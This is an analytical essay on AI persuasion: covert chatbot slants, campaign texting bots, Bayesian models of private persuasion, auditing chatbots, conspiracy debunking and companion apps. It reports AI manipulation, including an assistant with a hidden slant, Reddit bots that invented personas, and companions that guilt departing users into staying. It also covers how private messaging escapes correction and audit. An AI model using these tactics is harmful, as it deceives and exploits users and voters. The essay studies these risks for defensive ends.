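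Persuasion training alone would probably not close the gap. In the 2025 British study, it made open models only about a third more persuasive. A similar gain would raise the covert assistant's effect from 0.034 to about 0.045 standard deviations. A more forceful instruction might raise the effect further, but users would also be more likely to notice the persuasion.

### How often people bring up politics

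The social media pilot suggests that a provider would do better to wait until users raise a political subject themselves. Its influence would then depend on how often they do so. In the researchers' own service, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. About 0.74% concerned the November 2026 midterm elections.

Conversations with commercial chatbots look similar. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations that Americans had with its chatbot Claude during one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined to include following the news and finding government services. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, asked whom or what to vote for.

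These figures are shares of conversations, and a small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of users. On the service that Velez and colleagues built, the 0.74% amounted to 1,501 conversations about the midterms among 3,160 people, or nearly one for every two participants. A few enthusiasts may have accounted for most of them. But in the covert group, the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and those conversations reached 60% of the group.

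Interest in politics also rises sharply as a vote approaches. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. That is about ten times the share in late September. Persuasive effects fade, but they have little time to fade when someone hears an argument an hour before voting. However, most users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue, and many Americans had already voted.

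Requests for help with the decision itself were much more common in less prominent contests, such as elections for judges and ballot measures. Several voters interviewed in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) also relied on chatbots for local races that get little news coverage. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which told him that it should not say how to vote but could compare candidates using criteria he chose.

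Earlier experiments also found voters easiest to move in low-profile contests. Lin's team found a far larger effect on the Massachusetts ballot measure than in the presidential race, and ballot measures were among Kalla and Broockman's exceptions. The opportunity in a race for county judge could therefore be much larger than the national average of 0.01%.

A user who asks for help may also come away with stronger views instead of different ones. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might pick points that support a person's existing leaning, leaving the person "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." Experiments that measure whether people change sides would miss much of this.

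### When campaigns start the conversation

Campaigns can text voters instead of waiting for them to ask. During the 2026 midterms, a small industry sold AI systems for this. Deseret News (2026) describes one of them, Convos, which sends mass texts meant to get people to reply and talk to a chatbot built on the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points. Recipients can also reply later in the campaign.

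Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when a recipient replies. The first text is mass persuasion, and any conversation that follows is one-to-one. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, and by July it had about half that many.

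Some campaigns use the chatbots mainly to find out what voters think. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports on Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used it to text voters, saying he wanted people to feel heard. The systems can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what each voter cares about. In some cases they also try to change the voter's mind.

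The largest campaign for which figures are public took place in Wisconsin before the state's Supreme Court election in April 2026. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The texts identified the sender as a virtual assistant and invited questions. Just over 10,000 people responded.

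Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts by July and had held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It also said 5% to 10% of people respond to its texts. These figures are consistent only if many people received several texts or if many replies, such as requests to stop, did not lead to conversations.

| Invitation | Sent or shown | Conversations or replies | Share |
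|---|---|---|---|
| Texts supporting Chris Taylor in Wisconsin | More than 1.1 million people | More than 10,000 | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political's texts, early 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | About 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Chen and colleagues' paid Meta advertisement | 8,253 people | 73 | About 0.9% |

The rows measure slightly different things, since the Meta figure counts only people who sent at least two messages. Even so, texts from real campaigns did about as well as an advertisement that offered people a dollar to talk. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites CBS News reporting that another campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted.

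Most of these exchanges are probably short. Vector Political told NPR that 10% to 20% of those who respond continue for ten or more texts. If that holds for its 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, 2.5 million texts led to between 2,000 and 6,000 conversations of that length.

None of these accounts measures whether anyone changed their vote. Taylor won by a wide margin, but that doesn't show whether the chatbot helped. A rough calculation gives some idea of what it could have done. In the American presidential experiment, talking to the pro-Harris chatbot instead of the pro-Trump one raised intentions to vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points. If all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had moved that much, Taylor would have gained about 310 votes. If they had moved by 21 points, as people did after the open conversation about basic income, she would have gained 2,100. The second figure is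 very generous because it counts every reply, including "who is this?", as a full conversation.

Reply rates could also fall if every campaign adopts chatbots, because voters may start to ignore the texts. Jessica Alter, who chairs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told NPR that political texts worked until campaigns sent too many. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, was getting up to five a day and said she had no idea who was behind them.

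### Whether persuasion will stay scarce

Skeptics expect results like these to continue. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots are persuasive in experiments but calls this the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. They would also limit its good uses, such as encouraging people to quit smoking.

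Tadepalli goes further and argues that there is no evidence that AI persuasion works outside experiments. People who sign up for a study agree in advance to pay attention, whereas a canvasser has to get people's attention before they close the door. Study participants also may not hold their opinions very strongly.

Tadepalli's evidence from the midterms varies in quality. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, and Republicans, who did about 90% of that spending, lost badly. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas successful late persuasion by Republicans should have led polls to underestimate Republicans. But these were still ordinary advertisements, so their failure is weak evidence about persuasion in conversations. Many other things move an election by several points, and a few thousand votes won through text messages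 would be undetectable in such a result.

Foreign influence operations provide stronger evidence. OpenAI's first report on groups using its models for covert propaganda described five operations, and Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was responding. These groups were highly motivated and willing to lie, yet they could not find an audience. This evidence is limited because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches.

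By contrast, AI was persuasive in a field test on Reddit. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts with posts written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the accounts changed minds at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users. OpenAI had earlier put the same model at about the 78th percentile, using contractors' ratings of written arguments. The accounts invented experiences, and one posed as a rape victim, which may explain part of their success. People on this forum had asked for a debate, so the test shows that a chatbot's skill can carry over to the real world when it already has people's attention, but not that it can persuade people who came for something else.

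Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought, gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and judges that current AI's overall ability to influence people is somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. But in a December article, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) expects that it could soon exceed that of the best human persuaders.

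Others expect the obstacles to weaken even if the models get no better at arguing. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an early forum post, argued that short contact with strangers should rarely change what people do in important ways, while friends and partners probably have much more influence. On this view, influence is limited by the time spent with each person, so AI systems could have a very large effect without superhuman skill if people spent much of their day with them.

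Jones and Bergen suggest that people who treat a chatbot as an assistant, a colleague or a romantic partner may come to ask for its advice and defer to it, and that a company that depends on advertising might sell control over that advice. They also consider the possibility that language models will add little to existing persuasion, because advertisers, campaigns and governments have been refining their methods for so long.

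*AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, raises the possibility that if people come to search, shop and get political information only through AI, even small effects in each conversation could give the company behind the AI great power. But the essay adds that every new communication technology has caused similar alarm, and that people have often overestimated the effects.

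Greater reliance on chatbots would create more openings for covert persuasion, but the basic income experiment suggests that more openings alone would not make it powerful. Even if everyone in the covert group had heard the argument, an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on each of them would still have been less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. People would also have to discuss politics with chatbots at greater length, or give more weight to a brief remark from an assistant they trust.

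The evidence on trust is inconclusive. Velez and colleagues estimated a covert effect of 0.060 standard deviations among people who already trusted the service and 0.021 among those who did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They agree that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots more in daily life and in elections. But they note that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and such people are usually the hardest to persuade. The voters asking about judges and ballot measures may be an exception, because even someone who follows national politics closely may know nothing about a local judge.

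### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Providers could answer part of the question from their own records. Anthropic has published the share of conversations that ask for voting advice, but the share of users who ask at least once during a campaign would be a better measure of reach. Data on how long those conversations last and which contests they concern would also help. If the share of users grows from one election to the next, the skeptics' case weakens.

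No experiment has yet tested what happens when people raise a political subject on their own and the assistant answers with or without a hidden slant. The social media pilot came close, but the researchers had paid people to bring up the topic. A new test could use an unfamiliar ballot measure and randomly vary which side the assistant favored, with equal numbers of participants on each side to reduce the risk of changing a real result. An effect near 0.36 standard deviations would mean that covert persuasion is limited mainly by a lack of opportunities, which could change quickly. An effect near 0.07 would mean that something more fundamental than opportunity limits it.

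Experiments also need to last longer and use assistants that people already depend on, because a year with a companion chatbot might produce trust that four weeks of paid tasks cannot.

Text campaigns would be easier to study. A campaign could wait for people to reply, then randomly give half of them a persuasive chatbot and the other half one that only provides neutral information, such as polling hours. This would avoid the huge sample needed to compare everyone who gets a text with everyone who doesn't, since about 99% of recipients never have a conversation. If this design were used with the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin, and all of them answered a later survey, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about three percentage points in support for the candidate.

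## Whether private persuasion escapes notice and correction

If a campaign makes a false claim in a television advertisement, its opponents can record it, check it and answer it in front of the same audience. Legal archives of political advertisements make this easier. A private conversation may leave no record that an opponent can find, and the persuader can tell the next person the opposite. Economists have calculated how much this privacy helps a persuader, using models that assume listeners reason perfectly and know that someone is trying to persuade them.

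### From one judge to three voters

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) starts with a prosecutor who wants a single judge to convict every defendant, guilty or not. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and convicts if the chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the results honestly.

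If 30% of defendants are guilty, an investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows the investigation works this way, but a result that points to guilt still raises the chance of guilt to 50%, which is enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

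*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) applies the same numbers to a vote. A government wants to ban cars on certain days and needs approval from two members of a three-member committee. Each member thinks there is a 30% chance that the ban would benefit society, and approves if that estimate reaches 50%. The government will learn whether the ban is beneficial, but before it does, it commits to a rule for what it will tell the members.

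Suppose first that all three members hear the same public message. The government always recommends a beneficial ban, and it recommends a harmful one with probability q. After hearing a recommendation, each member works out the chance that the ban is beneficial:

chance that the ban is beneficial = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × q)

This reaches 50% only if q is no more than 3/7. At that limit, the government wins whenever the ban is beneficial and three times in seven when it is harmful:

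chance of winning with a public message = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60%

With private messages, each member still can't receive a false recommendation more than 3/7 of the time, or they would stop believing recommendations. But the government needs only two votes. When the ban is harmful, it can pick two members at random, recommend the ban to them and tell the third the truth. If it does this with probability r and otherwise tells everyone the truth, each member receives a false recommendation with probability 2/3 × r. The highest believable value of r is therefore:

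2/3 × r = 3/7, so r = 9/14

chance of winning with private messages = 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 75%

The government has to coordinate its messages. If it decided separately what to tell each member, it would win only about 58% of the time, less than with a public message. It would sometimes mislead only one member, which isn't enough, or all three, which is more than it needs.

In this example, each member approves 60% of the time under either rule, so an average of 1.8 of the three members approve whether or not the messages are private. The private rule wins a majority far more often because it doesn't waste a false recommendation on a third member when two are enough. An experiment that measured only the effect per exposure would not detect this difference.

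Secrecy therefore matters most when the persuader needs to pass a threshold, such as a majority. A charity that values every donation equally gains nothing from this tactic. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when the persuader's gains from each listener add up, and listeners care only about their own choices, the persuader can treat each listener as a separate problem. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, study a persuader who privately recommends a product to a group. If each customer is worth more when others also join, as with a messaging app, the persuader does best by making favorable recommendations coincide as much as possible. When everyone is equally hard to persuade, that amounts to a public message.

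### What the voters must not do

The 75% figure depends on each member acting only on their own belief. A more careful member would ask when their vote could change the result. If the ban is beneficial, all three members receive a recommendation, so no single vote matters. If it is harmful, exactly two receive one, and either of them could block the ban. A member who receives a recommendation can therefore change the result only when the ban is harmful, and should vote against it.

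The government can get around this by misleading one more person than it needs, so that nobody is decisive. With three voters, that means misleading all three, which is no better than a public message. In a larger electorate, one extra person hardly matters. Kerman and colleagues derive general formulas for n voters when k approvals are needed. As long as the result is below 100%, the government's chances are:

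public message: 2 × initial belief

private messages, ordinary voters: (n + k) ÷ k × initial belief

private messages, voters who consider whether they are decisive: (n + k + 1) ÷ (k + 1) × initial belief

The last formula applies when the vote need not be unanimous. The table uses the same initial belief of 30% and a simple majority.

| Voters | Public message | Private messages, ordinary voters | Private messages, voters who consider whether they are decisive |
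|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 67.5% |
| 101 | 60% | 89% | 88% |
| Millions | 60% | 90% | 90% |

The advantage of private messages therefore grows with the size of the electorate, but only for a sender who can reach each voter separately.

The assumption that the government commits to a rule is stronger. In the three-voter example, the rule sometimes requires the government to admit that the ban is harmful and lose the vote. A politician who has just learned that a policy is harmful may prefer to lie. If the government always misled two of the three members when the ban was harmful, a recommendation would raise each member's belief that the ban is beneficial to only 39%, and nobody would approve it.

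*Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) shows that private messages can work without the sender committing to a rule in advance, if voters are slightly less doubtful to begin with. A politician tells every voter when the facts are in her favor. When they are not, she picks just over half of the voters at random and tells them the same thing. If voters initially put the chance that the facts favor her between one-third and one-half, and the electorate is large enough, she wins whatever the facts are, so she has no reason to break her own rule. For example, her message raises a starting belief of 40% to about 57%.

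Voters could defeat all of these schemes by comparing messages. In the three-voter example, the voters receive different messages only when the ban is harmful. A misled voter who asks one of the other two what they heard has a 50% chance of finding the one who heard the truth. In Salcedo's election, about half of the voters hear the truth when the facts are unfavorable, so a misled voter who asked five randomly chosen voters would have about a 97% chance of finding one who had heard it. But friends are not a random sample, and a campaign that knew who talked to whom could send the same message to everyone in a group of friends.

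Chatbot conversations are harder to compare than recommendations. Two people may hear different arguments because they asked different questions, so a difference does not prove that anyone is lying. For that, they would need to notice a contradiction, such as a candidate's chatbot promising rent control to tenants and ruling it out to landlords.

Real voters do not know the rule a sender uses to decide what to tell them either. In the 2026 contests between human and AI persuaders, false claims had almost no effect on whether listeners felt misled. If listeners do not discount a persuader's recommendations, it could lie more than three times in seven. The models explain why privacy can help a persuader, but their percentages are not election forecasts.

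### When voters want different things

In these examples, all the voters want the same thing. If their interests differ, a public message can sometimes guarantee a win. In *Persuading Voters*, Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019) imagine three voters and a candidate who holds one of three positions, each of which appeals to a different voter. With no information about which position the candidate holds, all three voters slightly prefer the rival. If the candidate publicly and truthfully rules out one position, two of the voters see a 50% chance of getting what they want, which is enough to win their votes. The candidate can therefore win whatever their actual position is.

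Other examples show the opposite. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) describes an election with seven voters that a sender can always win with private messages but never with a public one. A public message would have to persuade four voters with different interests at once, and no such message exists.

Privacy can also make it easier to compute which messages will persuade best. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently find the best private messages under common voting rules. With public messages, even getting within a fixed fraction of the best result is intractable in general. But the sender in their model needs to know what each voter wants, so personal data would have a use that experiments on tailored arguments do not measure.

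A persuader may not need detailed information about voters to sway a large election. Heese and Lauermann (2025), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, study voters who have different preferences and some private information. Without a persuader, a large electorate reaches the result it would have chosen with full information. A persuader who supplies additional information can bring about any result in some equilibrium (a stable pattern of voting), even without detailed knowledge of voters' private information. The same election may also have other equilibria.

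Persuasion has firmer limits when people lose something personally by voting for a proposal. Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal Persuasion*, find that private messages still help the sender because some voters lose less than others. But the sender cannot be certain of winning if no voter, deciding alone and without persuasion, would have chosen the proposal.

### What a public message can do that a private one cannot

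People often base decisions on what they expect others to do. A worker may want to strike only if coworkers will strike too, and a villager may condemn a violent neighbor only if others will back them up. A public message can create common knowledge, meaning that everyone has heard it, everyone knows that the others have heard it, and so on. Someone who is told privately that others agree has little reason to be sure that they do.

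Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, tested this in San Bartolomé Quialana, a town of about 2,500 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. With UNESCO, he produced a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The town had no radio station but had a loudspeaker on the town hall roof. Hills kept the sound from reaching some homes.

Arias invited randomly chosen households within the loudspeaker's range to listen together in a cafeteria. Their neighbors could hear the same broadcast from home. Outside the loudspeaker's range, other randomly chosen households received the program on a CD, and the people delivering it hinted that it was an exclusive preview. The remaining households received nothing. Over the next few days, Arias surveyed 340 people in 200 households.

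The table shows how each group differed from the people who received nothing, after adjusting for age, gender, education and distance from the town hall.

| Outcome | Invited to the meeting | Within range of the loudspeaker only | Private CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the community sees violence against women as a serious problem, in standard deviations | +0.63 | +0.43 | −0.14 |
| Would step in or call the police if a neighbor beat his wife, in percentage points | +14 | +10 | −4 |
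| Signed a petition for a support group, in percentage points | +16 | +1 | −3 |
| Belief that violence will decline in the next generation, in standard deviations | −0.23 | −0.20 | +0.17 |
| Overall index of six outcomes, in standard deviations | +0.35 | +0.19 | −0.12 |

The CD had no detectable effect, although every household that received one reported listening to it. Only about a quarter of the households invited to the meeting sent anyone, but people learned from the invitation itself that others would be listening. People invited to the meeting scored half a standard deviation higher on the overall index than those who got the CD.

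The recording also said that the citizens of Quialana believed beating women was wrong. Hearing this on a CD at home did not detectably change how people thought their neighbors felt. A private chatbot that says "most people in your town agree" might also fail to change what users think their neighbors believe.

These results should be read with some caution. Arias randomly chose whom to invite, but the hills determined who could hear the loudspeaker, so the two parts of town may have differed in ways he did not measure. Only 35 households in the survey had received a CD. The CD's effect on the overall index could plausibly be anywhere from -0.47 to +0.23 standard deviations, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. People invited to the meeting may also have discussed the program afterward, which would make it hard to separate the effect of common knowledge from that of conversation.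 Arias also did not observe behavior inside people's homes, so some of the change may have been in what people were willing to say.

The public broadcast also seems to have made people more pessimistic about the future. Arias suggests that hearing the program together may have drawn their attention to how common violence was without giving them a way to act on it.

A fixed recording cannot answer objections, so the experiment does not show that a private conversation would have failed too. But it does show that a message's effect on isolated individuals is not all that matters. A movement that needs people to act together may gain more from one public message than from thousands of persuasive private conversations, while someone who wants to prevent joint action may prefer to keep those conversations separate.

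### Testing a chatbot from outside

Outsiders can investigate what a popular chatbot tells people in private, because anyone can open an account and ask it questions. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Outsiders could regularly send it the same prompts and notice when its answers become more political. A general left-wing or right-wing slant would be easier to detect than a slant on one issue, because it would affect answers on many subjects.

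Their basic income experiment gives some idea of how many prompts this would take. The assistant with the hidden instruction mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, so an auditor who held 87 similar conversations would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. One mention would be weak evidence, since an ordinary assistant might bring up the policy too. If an ordinary assistant did so in 0.5% of the same conversations, about 350 conversations with each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. The instructed assistant's effect on opinions, by contrast, was barely detectable after eight weeks with thousands of people.

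However, the auditor would have to choose the right prompts. An auditor using a standard political questionnaire might ask directly about basic income and get a balanced answer, while the persuasion took place in conversations about household budgets. The auditor would also need to compare the answers with ones from before the change, so testing would have to be routine.

A chatbot that argues differently with different people is even harder to test. Velez and colleagues' assistant argued against each person's own view, so an audit that averaged its answers to supporters and opponents could find little slant, because the arguments for and against would partly cancel out. Some slant would remain because arguments in favor of basic income were easier for the assistant to slip in. People assigned to hear those arguments had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income, compared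 with 1.8 for the others. To find this kind of persuasion, an auditor would need to use accounts with different political histories and compare what each one was told.

Outsiders have already found slants in this way. Golbeck ran a quick, informal test of Grok by asking it about a dog show photo, and Tsirtsis and colleagues audited its "Explain this post" feature more systematically. The feature's bias on abortion became clear across more than a thousand claims, though someone reading a single explanation would be unlikely to notice it.

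Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace that bias to one guideline because xAI had published the feature's instructions. Testing a chatbot with secret instructions can show that its answers lean one way but not why. Even published instructions may not explain a slant, since a company can also introduce one through training.

Outside audits measure what chatbots write but not whether anyone believes it. They also cannot show whether a slant is accidental or part of a deliberate campaign, although a sudden change after an update would be a reason to ask the provider for an explanation.

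### Campaign agents are harder to test

A campaign's chatbot may talk only to voters the campaign has chosen to text. Outsiders not on the list have no obvious way to start a conversation, and those on it see only the version meant for their type of voter. Sending hundreds of test messages from one phone would look suspicious. The campaign can also change the chatbot's instructions every day and shut it down after the vote.

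Recipients can take screenshots, however, and private messages are harder to keep secret when more people receive them. Suppose each person who hears a false claim has a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing it to a journalist or a rival campaign. A lie told to 50 people would have about a 5% chance of being passed on, while one told to 10,000 people, about as many as replied to the texts in Wisconsin, almost certainly would be. The true chance of disclosure is unknown and would be lower if the claim seemed ordinary. To show that people were told contradictory things, someone would also need to obtain both versions.

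This weakens the idea that a campaign could combine the secrecy of a private conversation with the reach of a broadcast. A small operation aimed at a few hundred voters in a local race would be much harder to detect and could still be large enough to affect the result.

Even after a rival discovers a false claim, a correction can reverse the false belief only if it reaches the person who holds it. A rival can answer a television advertisement by buying time on the same channel, but only a campaign that uses a chatbot knows which voters the chatbot misled. The rival may so have to broadcast the correction to everyone, including many people who never heard the original claim and might now remember it.

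### The privacy cost of reading conversations

Inspecting real conversations would avoid many of these problems. An auditor could see what people asked, how the system replied and whether it told different groups different things. But people also discuss their health, relationships and debts with chatbots. Deleting names may not protect someone who has described their job, their town and their illness. If the auditor works for the government, political conversations could also reveal how citizens plan to vote.

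A provider can reduce this risk by publishing only totals, as Anthropic did before the 2026 midterms. These totals show how often political subjects come up, but not whether the answers were slanted. The public also has to trust the company to count correctly, which is a problem if the company is the suspected persuader.

Another method is to replay users' messages. Velez and colleagues ran participants' earlier conversations through an assistant with the hidden instruction and counted how often it would have argued about basic income. A provider could do the same with the old and new versions of its chatbot and give outsiders only the differences. This would use realistic questions instead of an auditor's guesses. Someone would still need access to the original messages, and replaying them cannot show how users would have answered a changed reply.

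Users could also volunteer their own conversations, which would let outsiders check a system without the provider's cooperation. But volunteers may differ from other users. People who have discussed something embarrassing are less likely to take part, and those discussions could be the ones in which users were easiest to exploit.

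## Severe harm to a few people and small shifts in many

A chatbot can badly hurt someone who is easy to exploit even if it has almost no effect on its average user. It can also change the result of a vote without doing any user harm they would notice. People who disagree about whether private or mass persuasion is more dangerous are often counting different harms.

### Two invented cases

Both of these cases are invented. Each involves a chatbot with 10 million users, all of whom can vote.

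In the referendum case, the chatbot slightly favors one side, and support for that side among its users rises by 0.1 percentage points, or 10,000 votes. If those people would otherwise have voted the other way, the margin changes by 20,000, which could reverse a close result. The outcome affects everyone in the country, including people who have never used the chatbot.

In the crisis case, the chatbot harms almost none of its users, but it persuades 1 in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, to stop taking medicine they need. If each of those people loses 80 points on a 100-point scale of well-being, the average for all users falls by 0.0008 points, far too little for any survey to detect.

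Multiplying reach by the average effect works for votes, because every extra vote counts the same, but it doesn't work for injuries, because the average doesn't show whether a few people were severely harmed or many were slightly affected. The average would also fall by 0.0008 points if every user lost 0.0008 points, which would not be a disaster.

The two harms also differ in who might discover them and whether anyone can undo them. The losing side in a referendum has a strong reason to look for unfair influence, and a later vote can sometimes reverse the result. Each of the 100 people in the crisis case may think they are the only one, and some of the damage may be permanent.

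### When the user chooses the goal

If a smoker sets up an AI coach to help her quit, a more persuasive coach is probably a better one, because she chose the goal, can stop whenever she likes, and benefits if it works. Yet the coach has the same features that people fear in a campaign's chatbot. It talks to her privately, knows her habits and may be very persuasive.

A user who agrees to a goal has not agreed to every method of persuasion. She can accept blunt reminders or daily nagging, but inventing a medical study to frighten her would still be manipulation. A goal can also become harmful after the user has chosen it. Someone who asks for help losing ten pounds may develop an eating disorder, and a coach that keeps encouraging them to lose weight is still following the original request.

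Being able to stop matters only if stopping is reasonably easy. A user who relies on the coach for company can still delete the app, but that may feel like losing a friend.

The provider's interests may also conflict with the user's. A smoker who quits no longer needs the coach, so a company that charges a monthly fee loses a customer each time the coach succeeds. If the company judges the coach by how many minutes people spend with it, the coach may become very good at keeping people talking about smoking without getting any better at helping them quit. Charging only when a customer quits would reduce this conflict, although the company might then prefer customers who would have quit anyway.

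### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

People can also benefit from persuasion they did not ask for. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute that evidence over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something else. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

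Belief fell further in the treated group than in the control group, by 16.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the treated group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers found no sign that belief had recovered two months later, whereas the effects of political conversations faded substantially within a month.

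The researchers also checked whether some kinds of participants responded differently from the average. The estimated effect ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points, but belief fell in every group. The study had about 2,000 participants, too few to detect a bad reaction that affects 1 user in 100,000.

In 2026 the journal Science published an expression of concern about the study, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while the journal investigates. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the team had applied its rules for screening participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people and still show a drop in belief of about 20%. The figures given above for the separate experiments come from the original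 version and may change slightly.

Other experiments make it unlikely that these errors produced the result. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations with an AI made them less confident in those claims, and the people with the strongest beliefs changed the most. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted in most versions.

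The same kind of conversation can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by an average of 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1.

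Those averages are almost the same size, but they came from different patterns of change. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The researchers could see this only because they also compared how far individuals had moved.

The ordinary version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and was about as persuasive. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the average rise in belief fell to 4.6 points, while conversations arguing against the theories still lowered belief by 11. Correcting the false claims afterward left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers knew whom they had misled, which outsiders rarely know after a private conversation.

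### Companions that resist goodbyes

Companion apps offer the clearest evidence of a provider's interests working against a user's stated wishes. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extra purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

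Five of the apps used emotional manipulation in 37% of their replies to a goodbye. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon. Others begged the user to stay or described grabbing them by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, never used emotional manipulation. It is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to pursue a social purpose as well as profit. Flourish shows that a companion app can respond to a goodbye without manipulation, but one app cannot prove that the business model made the difference.

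The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. If it replied with an ordinary farewell, they stayed 16 more seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. If it replied, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra messages. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

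Losing 82 seconds is a minor harm, and the experiment does not show that anyone became dependent on a companion. Participants had talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes. Regular users may face these tactics more often, because people are more likely to say goodbye in long conversations. In records from real chatbots, more than half of the longest conversations included a goodbye.

Another experiment found that manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, especially if the language was needy or coercive. A company that tracked cancellations might therefore drop that language and keep the appeals to curiosity, which kept people on the app longest and caused less resentment.

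### Users in distress

Even a very small share of a popular chatbot's users can be many people. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025).

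| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures are estimates of how many people were in distress, not how many ChatGPT harmed. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. The same person can appear in more than one row. OpenAI warned that small changes in its methods could greatly change the estimates.

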